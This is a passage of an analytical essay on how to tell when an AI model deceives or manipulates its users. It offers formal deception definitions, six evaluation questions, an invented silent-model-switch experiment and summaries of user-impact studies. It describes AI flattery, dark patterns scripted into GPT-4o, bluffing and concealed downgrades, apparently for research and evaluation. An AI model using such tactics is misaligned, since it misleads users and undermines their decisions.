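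A companion app that begs a user not to leave doesn't fit the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, because the user can see what it is doing. The encyclopedia raises the same difficulty with nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips. A defender could answer that people who see the pressure and give in have still made their own decision, if for a bad reason. But then the definition excludes guilt trips, which most people would give as a standard example of manipulation.

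The definition can also cover too much. An assistant that puts the return deadline before the legal background isn't manipulating the laptop buyer, but the order affects what the buyer reads and remembers. The buyer probably won't notice this and couldn't easily find out why the answer came in that order.

Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The encyclopedia lists ten everyday tactics, such as charming people or threatening to withdraw a friendship, and notes that none of them bypasses reason completely. Subliminal advertising would do so if it worked as people imagine. A broader definition that counts any non-rational influence as manipulation would include harmless behaviour, such as dressing up for a job interview.

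Some philosophers treat manipulation as trickery that leaves people with a false belief, an unjustified emotion or some other faulty state of mind. This definition fits flattery but not nagging, since a parent nagged into buying a phone may have no false beliefs. Accounts based on pressure cover nagging but not Shakespeare's Iago, who ruins Othello by leaving a handkerchief where it will arouse suspicion. In 1978 Joel Rudinow combined the two ideas, defining manipulation as deceiving people or playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers more cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. Philosophers such as Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen have concluded that no strict definition will work.

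Tests that rely on intention are hard to apply to software. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tests variations of an interface and keeps whichever ones increase purchases or time spent. It may settle on tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Michael Klenk's account covers such cases because it defines manipulation as negligent influence, meaning influence without regard for whether the method shows people good reasons for what they do. Under this definition, training an assistant on thumbs-up ratings could easily count as manipulation.

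But carelessness doesn't always mislead people. Suppose a bank tests 20 warnings about fraudulent transfers and keeps the one that stops the most payments, without asking why it works. If it works because it describes the fraud clearly, the bank was careless in Klenk's sense, but its customers still acted for good reasons. Somebody would have to study the customers to find out why the warning worked.

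### Could the provider announce it?

Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle that the person acts on, is "incompatible with publicity". This test doesn't require a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places it in the second appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), and the wording comes from a translation quoted in the blog post *Publicity (I)* (2009). In *Publicity in morality* (2010), Brad Hooker defends a related requirement, that moral rules must be suitable for everyone to know and teach, against attacks by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer.

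For an assistant, the test is whether the provider could announce a practice without defeating its purpose. TurboTax's animation of its final checks fails this test, because it would have reassured few people if a caption had said that every customer sees the same animation.

The test's result, though, depends on how broadly the provider states the practice. Anthropic published its plan to weaken some of Fable 5's answers, but the plan could still have worked because users couldn't tell which answers it affected. The general policy could therefore be public even though each use of it relied on secrecy. Applying the test to each use would rule this out, but it would also rule out surprise parties, which wrong nobody but must be kept secret from the guest. A test for assistants should therefore be based on what happens when users learn the truth at the moment of use, and whether they mind.

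### A definition that a program can check

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate a formal definition that Ward developed with other colleagues. A sender deceives a target about a statement if:

1. the sender intentionally causes the target's decision,
2. the target falsely believes the statement, and
3. the sender does not believe it.

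The definition uses behaviour to determine what an agent believes and intends. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false. Roughly, a sender intends to bring about a decision if it would have been willing to behave differently had that decision been guaranteed.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small war game between a defender and an attacker. The defender has a 90% chance of being strong and is otherwise weak. It scores 2 points if the attacker doesn't attack and 1 point for doing what it prefers, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. The attacker sees what the defender does but not how strong it is, and wants to attack only if the defender is weak.

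A weak defender that honestly retreats draws an attack and scores 1. If it defends instead, the attacker believes it is strong and stays away, so it scores 2. If the attacker were certain to stay away, the weak defender would rather retreat and score 3. It therefore defends only to prevent the attack, which makes the bluff intentional. The attacker falsely believes that the defender is strong, and the defender does not believe this itself, so the bluff meets all three conditions.

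A flattering assistant may not meet the formal definition of deception. If training has taught it to treat users' ideas as brilliant, it may act in every way as though they were, and so "believe" its own praise. Park and colleagues' 2023 survey *AI Deception* counts flattery as deception if it systematically causes false beliefs for some purpose other than finding the truth, even if the system doesn't "know" it is misleading anyone. An assistant that bluffs in a poker game does meet the formal definition, even though the user asked to play.

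Sahbane and colleagues also compared two ways to train a sender not to deceive. The first removed the sender's influence over the target during training. This produced honest play in the war game, but the sender learned nothing in a second game, where it could score only by influencing the target's decision. It could usually do that by informing the target truthfully, but occasionally it could score more by misleading it. The second method started from a known honest strategy and accepted a better-scoring one only if it passed a check for deception. This worked in both games. These are toy examples, but an assistant with no influence on anyone is also useless, so it makes sense to compare a suspect design with an honest one.

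### The six questions

Together, these accounts and their failures suggest six questions about any design.

1. Do users hold a false belief after use? Trickery accounts and the formal definition both depend on this. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) also calls it a key thing to measure whether an AI system's outputs actually deceive the people using it. A judge who labels the text can't establish that.

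2. Would the truth change what they do? This is materiality, which the FTC also requires. It sets aside false beliefs that make no difference, such as when a model wrote the word "Paris".

3. Do they accept the design once told? This separates the poker bluff from a fraud. *All in one stroke?* (2021) suggests asking users which features of dark patterns they find unrecognisable, irresistible or unacceptable. The answers can differ, since someone may recognise a companion's pleading, object to it and still give in.

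4. Does the benefit survive disclosure? This applies Kant's test at the moment of use. If a design stops working when users know about it, its effect depended on their ignorance.

5. Would an honest design do as well? Adar's first rule for benevolent deception was to prefer such a design. The question also catches open pressure, because a plain goodbye serves the user at least as well as begging does.

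6. Can a user who asks get the full detail? Susser and colleagues' definition covers only influence that people couldn't easily discover. An assistant can give a short answer and still offer the exceptions, sources or model name to anyone who wants them.

### An experiment with a silent switch

Suppose a provider wants to test its practice of silently switching users to a smaller model when they reach a limit. It recruits people who agree beforehand that the study will withhold some details until the end, and randomly assigns them to three groups. The silent group uses the current design. The notice group uses the same design but sees a notice when the switch happens: "You've reached your limit, so a smaller model is answering." The choice group uses an honest alternative, in which the assistant pauses at the limit and lets users either wait for the stronger model or continue with the smaller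 one.

If a notice correcting a false belief changes what people do, the belief was probably affecting their decisions. But the interruption itself could also change their behavior, so a careful study would show the group that doesn't get the notice an equally long message about something irrelevant.

The researchers need four kinds of measurement. First, they ask participants which model wrote the answers and check their responses against the provider's logs. They ask after the last decision and mix the question in with others, because asking earlier would make people suspicious. Second, they record how often participants rely on right answers and on wrong ones. A calibration gap would show only whether people trusted the answers too much on average, and a notice that makes people distrust everything could close that gap without helping them spot errors. Third, the researchers measure outcomes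 such as money lost, since satisfaction can rise while people do worse. Finally, they explain what happened, show participants what they lost because of it, and ask whether they accept the design.

The numbers in this example are invented. Participants use the assistant to answer questions about consumer rights. The stronger model is right 90% of the time and the smaller one 75%. Participants can accept each answer or pay $2 for a check that always finds the truth. Accepting a wrong answer costs $10. Checking is worthwhile if answers are right less than 80% of the time, which is true of the smaller model but not the stronger one. In the choice group, two-thirds of people decide to wait, which takes time worth $3.

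| Invented results for ten questions after the limit | Silent group | Notice group | Choice group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wrong about which model answered | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Right answers that people checked | 8% | 40% | 20% |
| Wrong answers that people checked | 16% | 60% | 40% |
| Wrong answers accepted per person | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Cost per person of checks, errors and waiting | $23.00 | $19.00 | $15.60 |
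| Satisfaction before the explanation (out of 5) | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Accept their group's design afterwards | 22% | 71% | 84% |

In the silent group, 2.5 of the ten answers are wrong. The average participant checks one answer (0.6 right answers and 0.4 wrong ones), which costs $2, and accepts 2.1 wrong answers, which costs $21. In the notice group, the average participant checks 4.5 answers, which costs $9, and accepts one wrong answer, which costs $10.

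The silent switch does badly on these figures. Most people in the silent group had a false belief. People who saw the notice checked far more, so the truth is material, and few people accepted the silent design once they knew about it. The provider's best defence is that users get an answer instead of an error message, but disclosure doesn't remove that benefit, because the notice group got the same answers. The choice group did even better than the notice group.

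The researchers test whether users can get the full detail by asking the assistant which model is active and comparing its replies with the logs. If it names the wrong model in 30 of 100 attempts, users can't reliably get that detail by asking.

A provider that looked only at satisfaction would have kept the silent switch.

### Five behaviours compared

No one has run this experiment on all five behaviours in the table, so the entries are the most likely answers given the research so far. The first column assumes that the assistant is right about 72% of the time when it says "probably".

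| Question | "Probably" for 72% | Stored answer replayed at typing speed | Warm tone | Flattery | Silent downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief after use? | Usually only a small one | Yes, about when the model wrote it | For some, that the assistant cares | Yes, that the praise is impartial | Yes, about which model answered |
| Would the truth change what they do? | Only in close decisions | Rarely, unless the answer is out of date | Rarely, but it may for lonely users | Often, for example whether they apologise | Often, if errors are costly |
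| Accepted once told? | Probably | Probably, if the screen shows the date | Probably | Unclear, because people like it | Probably not on a paid plan |
| Does the benefit survive disclosure? | Yes | Easier reading would, but not credit for effort | Mostly | Partly | Yes, users still get an answer |
| Would an honest design do as well? | It is already honest | Yes, with a date and a "show all" button | Yes, if the facts stay the same | Yes, by disagreeing tactfully | Yes, with a label or a choice |
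| Full detail on request? | Yes, if the assistant can give a number | Only if the product keeps the date | Yes, if it says plainly that it is software | Poor, because it may defend its praise | Only if the software supplies the model's name |

Saying "probably" instead of giving a number is a helpful simplification for most purposes. A user whose decision depends on whether the probability is above 70% needs the number, and can ask for it. A warm tone is also acceptable if the provider has checked that it doesn't change the answers, since retraining a model for warmth can change them.

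Whether a replayed answer does harm depends on the question, so the provider can't judge all replays the same way. It could show dates on all stored answers, or use stored answers only for questions whose answers rarely change.

Flattery and silent downgrades do worst. The notice in the experiment would need careful wording for flattery, because telling people that an AI had written the reply did not weaken the reply's effect on their judgement. The notice might instead say "This assistant would probably have agreed with the other person too", which corrects the belief that the assistant's agreement is evidence of being right.

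### When the answers conflict

Adding up the answers would give a misleading score because the questions serve different purposes. If users hold a false belief that would change what they do, the design does harm that the provider has to justify. The provider can justify the harm only if users accept the design once told about it, the benefit is their own, and no honest design works as well. If users hold no such belief, the design may still be manipulative, and the relevant questions are whether users accept it once told and whether an honest design would work as well.

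When a design's benefit disappears on disclosure, that can count for or against the design. It counts against TurboTax's animation, because the company was probably profiting from its customers' mistake. The rehabilitation robot's false readings also stop working once the patient knows about them, but the patient may benefit from them. In some experiments on disclosure, people also did better when they believed a bot was human. Such a design can pass only if honest alternatives, like hiding the reading, have failed and people have agreed to the general practice in advance.

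Telling people the truth can sometimes leave them worse off. Suppose the smaller model in the invented experiment is right 88% of the time, almost as often as the stronger one, and each group checks as often as before. The silent group would then lose about $11.90 each and the notice group $13.30, because the notice prompts checks that aren't worth their $2 cost. This doesn't justify hiding the switch, because the notice could add that the smaller model is nearly as accurate on such questions. That would correct the belief without scaring people into needless checks.

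Another conflict arises when users hold a false belief that doesn't harm them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its result. It argues that deception is highly harmful as a process because it "always" circumvents people's rational decision-making. That seems too strong for someone who sees "Paris" appear at typing speed and makes no decision based on the speed. The argument is stronger when people make a decision based on a false belief, even if the decision turns out well. A patient who agrees to treatment because an assistant exaggerated its success rate has lost the chance to refuse it knowing the real rate, even if the treatment is good.

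A design that deserves suspicion can also pass the acceptance question. The companion apps' promise of "one more thing" didn't add to people's enjoyment, so a plain goodbye would have served them as well and saved them time. Yet the promise provoked little backlash, so a provider might conclude that it is harmless.

The user's acceptance is an even weaker defence of flattery, because flattery can also affect people who never agreed to it. For example, a user who accepts an assistant that always takes their side may not apologise to a friend they have wronged.

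### Tests on simulated users and real ones

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations with simulated users. It measures whether the models behave in ways that experts consider good or bad for users, but it can't show what happens to users afterwards. The benchmark is unusually broad, turning 26 existing benchmarks into 809 measures, each for one helpful or harmful behaviour. For every measure, the researchers generated three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user in conversations of up to six turns with ten models, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the 48,540 resulting conversations.

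The models showed the helpful behaviours in 68.7% of conversations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. Rates of avoiding harm ranged from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra, while rates of helping ranged only from 59.2% to 75.1%. A provider that measured only helpfulness would therefore miss most of the differences between models. The models did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour in only 16.3% of conversations, often because they did students' work for them.

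In one conversation, the user asked GPT-5.6 Terra about a job offer that meant moving away from family. The model first suggested ways to compare the options. When the user lost patience and demanded a definite answer, it wrote "Turn down this offer", and later admitted it had been too certain. A judge who read only the last reply would have missed this. But a real person might have wanted a verdict and been glad to get one, which the benchmark can't measure.

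The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, and reviewers judged that 61 of 86 sampled conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model. The rates therefore describe a stress test rather than ordinary use. Outside experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The model that played the users and the model that judged the conversations were also among the ten tested, and they ranked third and second for helpful behaviour. Favouritism is possible but unproven, and a judge from another company would help rule it out.

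*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) measured what 150 Americans decided when they used GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The model had instructions to use a dark pattern in 10 of its 28 replies. For example, it described one hotel in several warm sentences and a cheaper, higher-rated one in a single flat sentence.

A cartoon dog, run by a separate model, was meant to protect four of the five groups. Two of these groups got a briefing on dark patterns beforehand. In the other two, the dog barked during the conversation when it detected a dark pattern.

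| Protection | Steered suggestions that people followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning differed significantly from no protection. Half of the unprotected group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of the group that saw this warning. The researchers had expected the compulsory reply to work best. With 30 people per group, the study can't establish that the compulsory reply was worse than the dismissible warning, but it gives no reason to add the extra work of replying.

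People rarely noticed the manipulation. Participants could flag any reply they thought contained a dark pattern, yet 80% flagged none of the ten. Those who got the dismissible warning were no more likely to report afterwards that dark patterns had been present. A provider would have to measure both users' choices and their beliefs to find that the warning changed what they chose without making them more aware of the manipulation.

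The dog also gave false alarms. In the group with the dismissible warning, it barked at about 8.7 of the ten scripted dark patterns and at 4.1 of the 18 other replies, so nearly a third of its warnings were false. Some of those other replies may have contained unplanned dark patterns, but human coders found very few in a sample. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report how often people rejected steered suggestions but not how often they rejected good ones, so the warning may have made people better judges or only warier of everything. The invented experiment separates these possibilities by counting how often people check right answers and wrong ones. A group whose assistant used no dark patterns would also have been useful, since many people might have followed its suggestions anyway.

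*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents a prototype with a compulsory notice that identifies the type of pressure in the latest reply. Users can then open the reply to see the relevant wording highlighted, the name of the tactic, and a possible hidden incentive behind it. Knowing who might gain could help people decide whether to look more closely at a suggestion. But if a tool has access only to the conversation, the incentive it shows is a guess, and a wrong guess would give users a new false belief.

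### What can go wrong with the experiment

People tend to approve of whatever agrees with them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they already found partly credible with an AI that argued either for or against it. When the AI argued for the theory, they rated its arguments higher (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and found it more collaborative. Their trust in generative AI also rose more, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37. Asking these people which assistant they preferred would have favoured the one that promoted the conspiracy theory.

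Explaining the deception first should help, especially if people see how it harmed them, but someone who still believes the flattery may not accept that it did any harm. Researchers could also describe the designs to people who haven't used any of them and ask which they would choose. These people have no flattering judgment of themselves to defend, although they may not foresee how much they would enjoy one.

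Notices have a different problem, which is that people may not read them. If half the participants miss a notice, comparing the groups will show only about half its effect on those who read it. Researchers can correct for this with the belief measurements. In the invented experiment, the notice reduced false beliefs by 70 percentage points and losses by $4 per person. If it reduced losses only by correcting beliefs, each corrected belief saved

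$$\frac{\$4}{0.70} \approx \$5.70$$

That condition fails if some people checked more just because the message interrupted them. A single session can also overstate a notice's effect in daily use. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that people get used to repeated warnings, though changing a warning's appearance can slow this. A provider should therefore test a notice on people who have already seen it many times.

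Small harms are hard to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where δ is the average difference between groups and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If individual losses have a standard deviation of $12, finding a $4 difference takes about 144 people per group. Finding a 40-cent difference takes 14,400. A provider with millions of users can run that study, but few outside researchers can.

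An average loss of 40 cents may also conceal a serious harm, because the design could be costing 2% of users $20 each and everyone else nothing. A study that recruited only the people at risk could find the $20 loss with a few dozen participants, but researchers would have to know beforehand who those people were.
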